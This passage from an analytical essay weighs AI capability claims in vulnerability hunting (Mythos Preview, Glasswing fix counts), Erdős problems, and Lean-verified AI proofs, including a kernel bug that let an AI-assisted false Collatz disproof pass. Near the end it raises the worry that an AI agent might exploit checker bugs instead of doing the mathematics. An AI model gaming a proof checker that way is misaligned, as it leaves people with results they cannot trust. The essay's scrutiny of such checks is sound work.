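The small models had a much easier job than Mythos Preview. Fort showed them the one function that contained the flaw and told them that it handled data from the network. In some tests he also gave them a hint, such as a suggestion to consider what happens when a number wraps around. Mythos Preview started with the whole program and a prompt that amounted to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program." Fort acknowledges that his results are an upper bound on what the small models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan, but he points out that a good harness also narrows the search. Anthropic's harness had the model rank files by how likely they were to contain flaws, then assigned each copy of the model to a different file.

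A reader named Chase Brower found a worse problem when he gave one of the small models the repaired FreeBSD function and it still reported a flaw. Fort repeated the check on six models, three times each. Three models called the repaired code vulnerable every time, and only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time. A model that calls all code vulnerable would have passed Fort's original FreeBSD test.

The small models did worse on a subtler, 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD. An attacker can crash a machine by sending it an acknowledgment of received data that gives a starting number about two billion away from the correct one. OpenBSD compares these numbers by subtracting them, and a gap that large flips the sign of the result, so the system treats the number as both too low and too high. It then deletes the only entry in a list and tries to attach a new entry to the deleted one.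 GPT-OSS-120b worked out the whole sequence and another model worked out part of it, but a third said the code was robust.

The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles as small open models* reports a separate replication by the security firm Vidoc. Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, reproduced the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 missed it every time. Because an earlier model could reproduce the flaw, the flaw is weak evidence that Mythos was a leap in hacking ability.

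In *System Over Model*, Fort also answers the complaint about short extracts with a simple scanner that gives a cheap model every file in a program, one at a time, and then has the model review its own findings. Given the full 1,653-line FreeBSD file, GPT-OSS-120b found the flaw in all three runs and did not report it in the repaired version. Fort then used another cheap model, GPT-5.4-nano, to scan the whole core of FreeBSD, about 35,000 files. Hundreds of candidates survived the automatic review, and he examined the best 30 to 40 more closely with coding assistants. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one new bug, and the security team began investigating a memory error about 26 years old. The scan and Fort's other experiments cost under $100 in total. APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), which replicated such discoveries with commercial models, also credits the harness for them.

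This is much better evidence than the eight-out-of-eight result, because nobody told the model which function to read. It shows that cheap models can find real, previously unknown bugs in a very large program. But Fort already knew about the FreeBSD flaw when he tested his scanner on it, and he doesn't say whether that flaw would have ranked among the 30 to 40 candidates worth a closer look.

None of this work matches the exploits. The full attack on FreeBSD needed more than 1,000 bytes, but the flaw left room for only about 304, so Mythos Preview split the attack across 15 requests. When Fort described the problem to the small models, none of them suggested this, though some suggested other workarounds, which he did not test. He accepts that models like Mythos are clearly better at this step.

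### One flaw in curl

Sceptics could also point to curl, a program that transfers data over the internet and runs on billions of devices. Other AI tools had already searched it for flaws. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, signed up for access to Mythos Preview but never got it, so someone else ran the scan and sent him the results. Stenberg (2026) recounts in *curl up 2026 summary* that the report listed five "confirmed" flaws. After several hours of checking, his team accepted one as a low-severity flaw, classed another as an ordinary bug and rejected three as false alarms. He concluded that "the big hype around this model so far was primarily marketing".

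Earlier AI tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, including probably a dozen or more published security flaws. Stenberg noted that the first tools had more and easier bugs to find, so the raw counts aren't a fair comparison. Epoch AI instead concludes that earlier tools seem to have found everything Mythos Preview would otherwise have found.

But curl still had more flaws. Later in May, Stenberg had twelve confirmed ones waiting for publication. In October, in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg (2026) announced 22 more, one of high severity. He doesn't say which tools found them, and some may be in code added after the scan, but the scan very likely missed a good number. A single scan is also weak evidence of what repeated searches with the same model would have found.

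### Better model or bigger budget?

Epoch AI found no unsaturated benchmark for detecting flaws in source code, so it looked at the flaws that organisations publicly record. Across 21 organisations, the number of high- and critical-severity flaws was 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. The timing fits both the release of Mythos Preview and the arrival of up to $100 million in credits. Those credits paid for a great deal of searching, and any competent model will find more flaws if people use it more.

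A small calculation can separate the two effects. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each search by an older model has a 0.2 percent chance of finding any particular flaw. A newer model has double that chance, 0.4 percent. If *p* is the chance per search, the expected number of different flaws found after *n* searches is 100 × (1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ).

| | 100 searches | 1,000 searches |
|---|---|---|
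| Older model | 18 flaws | 86 flaws |
| Newer model | 33 flaws | 98 flaws |

Last year the program's owner ran 100 searches with the older model and found 18 flaws. This year the owner received credits, ran 1,000 searches with the newer model and found 98. The older model would have found 86 flaws with 1,000 searches, so the larger budget alone accounts for 68 of the 80 extra flaws. The public record contains only the totals of 18 and 98, which look like a fivefold leap.

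The table also shows that a large search budget can hide a real improvement. With 100 searches each, the newer model finds nearly twice as many flaws as the older one. With 1,000 searches each, it leads by only 98 to 86, because both models have found most of the flaws. A saturated benchmark hides differences in much the same way.

A model that finds more flaws per search can still find fewer per dollar. Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens for Mythos Preview after the credits, and Fort lists Opus 4.6 at $5. If both models use the same number of tokens per search, 100 searches with Mythos Preview cost as much as 500 with Opus 4.6. The 500 Opus searches would find about 63 flaws, compared with 33 for the 100 Mythos searches.

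The result changes if the older model cannot recognise some flaws at all. If it cannot recognise 30 of the 100, it will never find more than 70, however much anyone spends. Anthropic searched OpenBSD about a thousand times with Mythos Preview, for under $20,000 in total, and found the 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other problems. For a baseline comparison, one could spend the same amount searching OpenBSD with Opus 4.6 and see which of these problems it missed.

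The closest thing to such a test is Anthropic's own trial on 7,000 entry points. With one attempt at each, Mythos Preview caused a little more than twice as many minor crashes. That is a solid improvement per attempt, but it does not show which model finds more for the same money.

Epoch AI thinks the practical gain may be fewer false alarms and better judgements of how serious a flaw is, both of which save time for the people who check the results. Some Glasswing partners were enthusiastic. Mozilla considered the model as good as elite security researchers, although the model found no new kinds of flaw. But the partners received free credits, so they were not neutral.

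### The count in November 2026

By November there was also a record of what had happened to the flaws. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, had tracked Glasswing since April. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares 37,966 findings with 217 marked as fixed, only 15 of them since early September. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) breaks down the 7,349 findings in Anthropic's public ledger: 217 fixed, 4,866 others reported to the software's maintainers, 193 not yet reported, 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn.

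Anthropic's dashboard (2026) counts 629 patched flaws, while VulnCheck counts 217. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the two use different definitions. Anthropic includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, while VulnCheck includes only those with the status "fixed" in the ledger. Neither count includes flaws that Glasswing partners found and quietly fixed in their own products. Anthropic said in May that one release from its partner Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of patches.

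The 37,966 findings are a poor baseline for judging how many flaws have been fixed. They are candidates, and outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them. Maintainers are also unlikely to fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings, and 12 percent of those had a patch. In May, Openwall (2026) quoted the same dashboard at 1,596 reported and 97 patched, or 6 percent. The patched share therefore doubled in about five months, while the number of reported findings without a patch tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,500.

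Human checking causes much of the delay. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes the company as "bottlenecked" on its capacity to validate findings. Anthropic now sends unchecked reports to maintainers who ask for them, so those maintainers do the checking.

curl was one of the projects that took part, and it received 45 reports. Of the 34 published by early November, VulnCheck counts 19 that curl rejected as security flaws, six that it accepted as low severity and nine still under assessment. Stenberg says that 41 of the 45 identified real problems. Both counts can be right, because a bug may be real and still be useless to an attacker. Stenberg called the severity of the findings trivial and thought about leaving the scheme.

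Garrity cites curl's rejections to question Anthropic's claim that 94.2 percent of findings are real. But that rate covers only the findings that outside firms reviewed, and it includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers don't plan to fix. The stronger criticism is that the model overrates severity. In April, Anthropic's contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 percent of 198 reports. But KIberblick cites a later analysis in which Claude rated 91.5 percent of flaws high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent. If that gap holds more widely, the description "thousands of high-severity flaws" was too generous.

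Garrity also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws he could attribute to Anthropic. This is weak evidence of the model's ability, because it reflects which flaws attackers chose to use, and most of them did not have Mythos Preview.

The duplicates are more relevant to whether finding these flaws required a new model. They make up more than a fifth of the ledger. In June VulnCheck had already noticed patches older than Anthropic's reports, and an OpenSSL flaw that AISLE had found and fixed first. Each such case shows that someone else could find the flaw. But that person may have been a Glasswing partner using Mythos Preview, and some duplicates may be two reports from Anthropic itself. Investigators would need to know who found each flaw first, and with which tool, to use the duplicates as a baseline.

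## Erdős problems that GPT-5 was said to have solved

In October 2025, OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had solved ten old problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The issue was again who had found the results first. Erdős posed thousands of problems, and in 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website that marks each one as open or solved.

One evening that October, Mehtaab Sawhney of Columbia University was browsing Bloom's site and thought problem 339 looked too easy to still be open. He asked ChatGPT, which pointed him to a published solution. *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math* (Howlett, 2026) reports that Sawhney then contacted Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, and that together they used ChatGPT to find existing solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11.

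OpenAI staff described the work in a series of posts on X. Marcus, in *Erdosgate*, quotes an 11 October post in which Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, joked that the model had solved a problem by realising that somebody had solved it 20 years earlier. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* recounts that Sellke then posted about the ten problems, describing them as "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, went further, writing that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems that had all been open for decades.

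Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had only found papers he had missed. *OpenAI's 'embarrassing' math* (Ha, 2025) quotes his explanation that the site lists a problem as open when "I personally am unaware of a paper which solves it." Demis Hassabis, head of the rival laboratory Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing.

Weil deleted his post, and Bubeck deleted one in which he said the model "found" solutions. Bubeck later wrote that his posts had "created a lot of unnecessary confusion" and that he had been excited about how such tools help researchers use existing work. He also said that his 11 October post had obviously been tongue-in-cheek.

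Sellke correctly said that the problems were "listed as open" on a website, but Weil called them "previously unsolved", which was false. The change was easy to miss because "found" can mean either locating a paper or working out a proof.

GPT-5's literature search was a success, finding ten solutions unknown to the person who kept the list. The Decoder reports that Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, saw this kind of time-saving work as the most immediate use of AI in mathematics.

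In February 2026, Howlett reported that AI tools had helped move about 100 Erdős problems to the solved column since October, mostly by finding existing solutions. The next day, Semafor cited that article in a newsletter item headlined *AI solves tens of unsolved math problems* (2026), which again made finding existing solutions sound like discovering new ones.

### Why novelty is hard to establish

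Solutions to obscure problems are easy to overlook. Howlett explains that they are rarely worth submitting to a journal, other papers rarely cite them, and some never mention Erdős. Google's Gemini found that an offhand remark in a 1981 paper had settled problem 1089 without the paper's author realizing.

Even a careful person can miss an old solution. On 25 December 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted an AI-written proof for problem 333 and said it was, to his knowledge, the first Erdős problem a language model had solved alone. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that within hours another user pointed to a solution in a 1977 paper by Erdős. Barreto wrote that he had now "fallen for this twice" and asked everyone on the site to search the literature harder.

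Sometimes no paper contains the answer to a problem, but a known theorem gives it almost at once. For example, perhaps nobody has published the statement that infinitely many prime numbers end in the digits 77. But Dirichlet proved in 1837 that a sequence of whole numbers increasing by a fixed step contains infinitely many primes if the starting number and the step have no common factor greater than 1. The sequence 77, 177, 277, ... meets this condition because 77 and 100 have no such factor. A model that gives this answer has answered an open question but hasn't added much to mathematics.

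A solution can also be new because few people have looked for one. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran Gemini on 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open. They addressed 13, five with solutions that seemed new and eight by finding solutions in the literature. They concluded that these problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult.

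Their count of new solutions has been falling, which can happen without any change to the proofs. It dropped to five in February, when they reclassified the solution to problem 935 as a rediscovery. By August, Quanta Magazine put the count at four new solutions and nine old ones.

Even when a search finds an older proof, it can't show where the model's version came from. Feng and colleagues warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces work from its training data.

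Models can also invent literature. Google DeepMind found that several failed proof attempts by its system AlphaProof Nexus relied on hallucinated results, which were presented as established but did not exist (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*). A model's claim that a result is already known therefore needs checking as much as a claim that it is new.

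### Keeping a public record

Much of the checking took place on Bloom's site, where he had added a comment section in August 2025. Anyone could post a proof there, and anyone else could reply with an error or an older paper. Tao also started a public page that records what AI tools have contributed to each Erdős problem. Howlett's description of its entries in February 2026 distinguishes three kinds of contribution:

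| Contribution | Frequency among about 100 problems |
|---|---|
| Finding an existing solution | Most |
| Combining known theorems into a new or improved solution, often in dialogue with a mathematician | Many |
| Writing an original proof for a never-solved problem, with little human input | At least two |

A single total would hide these differences. Someone who reads "AI helped with 100 problems" could think this meant 100 new theorems, but only a handful of the entries at that point came close to what Weil had claimed.

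Willems, in *Erdős problems in the AI era*, counted 576 resolved problems and 645 unresolved ones on Bloom's whole list on 17 October 2026. The resolved share had risen from 35.5 to 47.2 percent since September 2025, but the number of unresolved problems had barely changed because Bloom and his contributors kept adding more. These totals don't separate the work of people from that of AI.

These totals also lag behind events, because editors need time to read a claimed solution before they change a problem's status. Willems found only one newly resolved problem between 9 September and 17 October, although OpenAI had released hundreds of manuscripts on 6 October, including solutions to many difficult Erdős problems. A flat line on the chart may just mean that editors haven't finished reviewing recent solutions.

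### The first new solutions

Barreto tried again in January 2026. He and Liam Price, who had dropped out of university, used GPT-5.2 Pro to find a solution to problem 728, which concerns when certain numbers divide others. The model made little progress when they told it that nobody knew the answer to a problem, so they had learned to present problems as easier than they were. Aristotle, a system from the start-up Harmonic, then produced a Lean version of the solution.

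This time the search found no earlier solution, so the theorem appears to be new. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, a write-up of the proof, notes that one of the searchers was KoishiChan, a forum member who had often found older papers containing solutions credited to AI. Tao called the result a milestone, but added that people had already proved similar results by similar methods.

In May, Tsoukalas and colleagues reported that AlphaProof Nexus had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, for a few hundred dollars each. The system writes its proofs in Lean. After each success, experts on the team confirmed that the Lean statement matched the original question. They published the proofs, and the results went onto Tao's page, where others could look for earlier solutions.

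The nine solutions cover seven numbered problems, since two had two parts each. Two of the nine solve variants of the listed problem, and Erdős did not pose one of those variants himself. This doesn't make the proofs less correct, but "nine Erdős problems" slightly overstates what was solved.

The evidence that the proofs are new is also stronger for some of the nine problems than for others. Several earlier papers had addressed problem 12, which dates from 1970, and specialists who study a problem closely would probably notice if someone had already solved it. For a problem with no such history, the main evidence is that Bloom's site listed it as open and that nobody has since reported an older proof. The main text of the paper describes no separate literature search for the nine. It does report a manual check for earlier proofs of 44 other conjectures, taken from an encyclopedia of number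 sequences, that the system proved.

Tsoukalas and colleagues also tested a much simpler agent, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a proof and corrected it using error messages from Lean. It also solved all nine, though at greater cost on the hardest ones. The same agent solved none with smaller Gemini models. This suggests that the model mattered more than the elaborate harness, at least on these nine. The comparison can't show whether the simple agent would have solved others that the full system missed.

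### The unit distance problem

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced a result on the far more famous question of how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives about 2*n* pairs, because each point away from the edge has four neighbours at distance 1 and each pair uses two points.

Erdős found that a longer distance produces more pairs. In the same grid, a point has 12 partners at distance 5. Four are along its row and column, and eight are at an angle, because 3² + 4² = 5². That gives about 6*n* pairs, and shrinking the grid by a factor of five makes the distance 1. Larger grids allow distances at which points have even more partners, so the number of pairs per point keeps rising, but extremely slowly.

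In 1946 Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better than this. More exactly, he thought the largest possible number of pairs is *n*^(1+o(1)), where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. An unreleased OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by showing that, for infinitely many values of *n*, some arrangements have at least *n*^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number.

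Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014. Doubling the number of points multiplies *n*^1.014 by about 2.02, a gain of roughly one percent per doubling. Under Erdős's conjecture, any such gain would shrink toward zero as the number of points grows. The exact maximum is still unknown.

Each point of Erdős's grid can be treated as a number *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. Erdős kept this number system and used more and more primes to get distances shared by many pairs of points. The model instead kept a fixed set of primes and moved to larger and larger number systems, using the numbers in each system to place points on the plane.

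According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Lijie Chen ran the model, and Sellke and Sawhney verified its proof. OpenAI then brought in outside mathematicians. Nine of them, including Bloom, wrote a companion paper, *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), with a shorter proof and their own comments. A formal proof in Lean later confirmed the theorem.

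The theorem was almost certainly new. Noga Alon, a leading specialist, believes everyone working in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem. Most of them expected the conjecture to be true, and Erdős had offered $500 for a proof or disproof. A published disproof would have been very hard to overlook, unlike the solution to problem 339.

Checking whether the ideas were new took more work. Alon and colleagues traced the main ingredients to earlier papers in number theory, some of them on quite different questions. They found that the use of ever larger number systems was new in this setting, though mathematicians had used it elsewhere. One of the nine, Melanie Matchett Wood, objected that the model's paper failed to cite closely related work. She wrote that readers would assume a human author who left out such references hadn't known about them, but the model was in some sense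 familiar with all of that work. A later, separate dispute over a Navier–Stokes proof also concerned borrowed methods.

Wood also thought the same experts would have found the counterexample themselves if somebody had assembled them a month earlier and asked them to look for one, though she added that nobody had a reason to do so. Her guess is hard to test, and the experience of Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, counts somewhat against it. He had tried to build a counterexample from other number systems and failed. He had thought of letting the systems grow, but considered it a "very scary" approach that often doesn't work out.

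Sawin explained that the idea was unattractive because the most natural extension of Erdős's method, swapping in another fixed number system, gives a result no better than the original. A mathematician who tried this would see no sign that a sequence of systems could help. Bloom concluded that the same person would have needed to doubt Erdős, persist with an unpromising approach and know the right part of number theory.

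Alon and colleagues say that the model produced the mathematics of the original proof in one go, and that people then used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to improve the writing. OpenAI says it was testing the model on a collection of Erdős problems, but its announcement doesn't include the number of problems the model failed to solve.

### A poor guide to 2026

The sceptics were right about Weil's post, but some commentators drew a much broader conclusion from it. *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check* (Olson, 2025) treated the blunder as the latest sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligent machines was getting "ever fuzzier".

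The episode was weak evidence about whether GPT-5 could prove the ten results without the papers, because nobody had tested that. Sawhney and Sellke had asked it to find papers, and it did. The correction showed that the announcement was false, not that GPT-5 had tried to prove the results and failed. The episode was good evidence about how carefully OpenAI staff checked their posts, and perhaps a reason to examine the next one more closely.

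Expert opinion also went out of date quickly. In February 2026 Howlett wrote that AI was "nowhere near" solving major open problems, and the mathematician Daniel Litt told him that certain corners of the internet had vastly overhyped every individual result. Three months later Litt was one of the nine who wrote about the unit distance proof, which he called the first autonomous AI result that he found exciting in itself. Bloom had put the problem on a list of his top ten Erdős problems in April, partly to show that not all Erdős problems were trivial, and hadn't expected a solution within about a month.

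Bloom later helped design a test that avoids much of the confusion of October 2025. He chose what he considered the most difficult and interesting Erdős problems still open in August 2026, and Epoch AI turned them into a benchmark of 68 conjectures. In Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved two with one attempt each and a budget of $300 per attempt. It solved three more in additional attempts, and the four other models tested solved none.

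Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had together solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them through OpenAI's October release. Every model that Epoch AI had tested by then had a training cutoff of June 2026 or earlier, before any of the solutions appeared, so none could have memorised them. The models could still have learned the methods from older papers, and Bloom and his co-author note in *FrontierMath Erdős* that experts may need time to tell a significant new idea from repackaged work.

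## Checking proofs by computer: OpenAI's 722 manuscripts and the Riemann hypothesis

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by one of its models, with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. Nine mathematicians had worked through the unit distance proof in May. Nobody could organise a similar review of 722 manuscripts at once, so verification depended heavily on what a computer could check. About 45 percent of the manuscripts came with Lean code, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Kevin Buzzard's blog Xena. Buzzard is a mathematician at Imperial College London who translates mathematics into Lean.

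OpenAI has withdrawn three of the manuscripts because of a sign error, which is the kind of mistake that Lean catches. None of the three had Lean code, but this is only weak evidence that the manuscripts with Lean code are more reliable. All three withdrawals resulted from the same kind of mistake, and more than half of the manuscripts had no Lean code, so the mistake could easily have occurred only in those by chance.

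Lean code can also cover less than a reader would expect. Buzzard counts 290 theorems that came with code, but for around 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. Paper 194, for example, presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, which compares a number called the multiplicity for two algebraic systems, one of which extends the other. The main theorem in the Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Buzzard calls an impressive achievement in its own right, but the conjecture itself still depends on the written proof. A Mathstodon user, theHigherGeometer (2026), believes that the code for a manuscript on the homotopy hypothesis has the same gap. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, but readers could easily assume that a computer has checked the main theorem of any paper that comes with Lean code.

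An earlier, much smaller release was easier to check. On 1 August OpenAI had published ten results in 249 pages, produced by an internal model that the accompanying files call Astra. They included solutions to three Erdős problems and counterexamples to Connes's rigidity conjecture, which concerns infinite groups. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) reports that the work took a week and about $2,000 of computing, not counting the model's training or the human work around it. Each result had a Lean proof, and OpenAI listed twelve main statements and where to find them in the code. Mathematicians could read those statements instead of all 249 pages to see what the computer had checked. The list gave the review status as "agent-reviewed", so human review had yet to begin.

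### Four tests for a Lean proof

Buzzard's post sets out four questions to ask about a Lean proof, especially one that an AI system wrote:

1. Does the formal statement match the theorem in the paper?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Is the proof valid?

His example for the first question is an attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem. In ordinary notation, the Lean code states that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ* for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* ≥ 3. This is false, though it looks right, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and the two sides are equal when *a* = *b* = *c* = 0 and *n* = 3. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement, but should never accept a proof of it.

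A mistake in the other direction is more dangerous. Suppose someone tries to repair the statement by requiring *a* to be positive, but types *a* < 0 instead of *a* > 0. No natural number is less than zero, so the statement now covers no cases. That makes it true, and Lean would accept a proof of a line or two. A computer can't catch this mistake because the proof does prove what the code states, so somebody has to read the statement.

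That can take a long time. A draft Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. The start-up Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions, and Buzzard hasn't met anyone who has carefully checked all of them. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. If a definition accidentally left a group off the list, the theorem would be false and the proof would fail. But if a definition let extra groups onto the list, the theorem would be weaker and probably easier to prove, so a successful proof doesn't rule out that kind of error.

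Compiling means having the computer run through all the files and build the proof. This is simple for short proofs, but Buzzard's own machine ran out of memory on Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is 13 million lines long. He declined to comment on the result until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He also ran the code in a sandbox, because unfamiliar code could delete his files.

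Lean code can compile and still prove something other than the statement a person read. Lean lets programmers change how it interprets what they write, so somewhere in a million lines, "FermatsLastTheorem" could be redefined to mean 1 + 1 = 2. A tool called Comparator guards against this. Someone first writes a short challenge file containing only the statement, using definitions from a trusted source, usually Lean's mathematics library, Mathlib, which human experts check. According to the Lean reference manual, Comparator then builds the proof in a sandbox, exports it as plain data, and checks outside the sandbox that the theorem proved is the one in the challenge file.

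Judging whether the proof is valid also requires knowing what it assumes. An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof, and Mathlib uses three standard ones. A programmer can add others, and could declare the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom in one line and "prove" it in the next by citing that axiom. Programmers can also write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, which is useful for work in progress but leaves every result that depends on it unproven. A single Lean command lists the axioms behind a theorem and reveals both added axioms and uses of "sorry". After that check, the remaining risk is an error in the kernel, the small program that checks each step.

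A Lean proof that passes all four tests shows that the theorem is true. The written proof next to it may still be wrong, or may take a different route, as *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) found with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) says that many of the written proofs in the October release differ from their Lean versions.

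Buzzard had no reason to think the October proofs would fail the tests, but in mid-November he wrote that nobody had yet run the tests systematically. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) describes downloading all the Lean proofs and checking that they were internally consistent. This check is useful, but it can't reveal another paper 194 because McBurnett didn't try to understand the statements.

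### A false disproof that passed two checkers

The kernel itself failed in the summer of 2026. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Kumar's disproof contained no "sorry", and the kernel accepted it.

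de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains what went wrong. Leonardo de Moura created Lean. The kernel is supposed to check that every part of a definition is of the right kind, such as a number where the definition calls for a number. For some nested definitions it builds a simplified copy and checks that instead. Parts that the data never used disappeared from the copy, so the kernel never looked at them. A proof could hide nonsense there and derive a contradiction, and in logic any statement at all follows from a contradiction. Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour after they received a report of the bug.

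The disproof had also passed nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language. Nanoda checked the part that Lean's kernel skipped, but a separate bug made it accept the nonsense. Nanoda's developers had already fixed that bug, but the disproof was checked with a version about a week old that still had it. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, though he couldn't rule out that the model had seen the report of the bug.

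The computer scientist Lawrence Paulson wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), a post on his blog Machine Logic, that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Two days later de Moura reported several such cases. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had searched Lean's kernel with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity and found more mistakes, all of which nanoda caught. Independent checkers therefore help, though the Collatz case shows that two can fail together, particularly if one is out of date.

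Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, then built con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem. The proof assumes that standard set theory contains no contradiction. According to de Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), the proof also relies on Lean's official kernel, which checked it, and con-leche could still go wrong if the compiler that turns it into a running program has a bug. Breitner therefore wrote a second version, con-ron, in the programming language Rust, because the same bug is very unlikely to exist in both languages' compilers.

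Some people worried that an AI agent might look for a bug in Lean instead of doing the mathematics. Breitner (2026) says in *Riemann con leche* that he has never seen an agent try this unless asked.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, posted a four-page note saying that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The proof came without a paper and consisted of 175,187 files of Lean code, about 17 million lines with no comments.

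The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which takes a complex number *s* (a number with a real and an imaginary part) and returns another. When the real part of *s* is greater than 1, the function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + ..., and mathematicians extend it to every other input except 1. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all its other zeros have real part 1/2.

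These zeros determine how far the number of primes can differ from the standard estimate. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and the estimate is about 78,628, which is 130 too high. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the error for primes up to *x* grows no faster than the square root of *x* times the logarithm of *x*.

The formal statement was unusually easy to check because Mathlib already contained it. The statement is that if the zeta function is zero at *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor of the form −2(*n* + 1) for a natural number *n*, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. Counting 0 as a natural number made the Fermat statement wrong, but it is needed here because *n* = 0 gives the trivial zero at −2. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted this definition before anyone had a proof to check against it.

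Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran most of the other checks on the day of the announcement and published a log. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded these results:

| Check | Result by 22:05 UTC on 20 November |
|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 files | No errors |
| List the axioms behind the main theorems | Only the three standard ones |
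| Compare the Mathlib files with the official copies | Identical |
| Replay every file through Lean's kernel | All accepted |
| nanoda, on the full exported proof | Accepted in 28 minutes |
| con-leche, newest version, on the full exported proof | Accepted in just over 3 minutes |
| lean4lean, another independent checker, file by file | All accepted, five of them after a rerun with a higher step limit |
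| con-leche's comparison of the statements | All match Mathlib's definitions |
| Older versions of con-leche and con-ron | Declined, because they don't support one type of definition in the proof |
| Lean's kernel, on the full exported proof | Still running |
| Comparator | Statements and axioms passed, kernels still running |

The checks on the exported proof matter because Alpöge's code used Lean 4.33.1. In September, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) had shown that a bug outside the kernel could make that version display a nonsensical proof as correct. An exported proof is only data, so nothing in it can run and interfere with the checker.

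On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the statement and the proof were correct and that all four of Buzzard's tests were satisfied. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof.

The certification may have listed one check before it finished. It includes Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the exported proof, but *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reported that this run was still unfinished the next morning. This hardly matters, since the same kernel had already accepted every file separately and several other kernels had accepted the export.

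On 25 November Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran Comparator on it with all six kernels that ship with Lean, and after five hours all six had accepted the proof.

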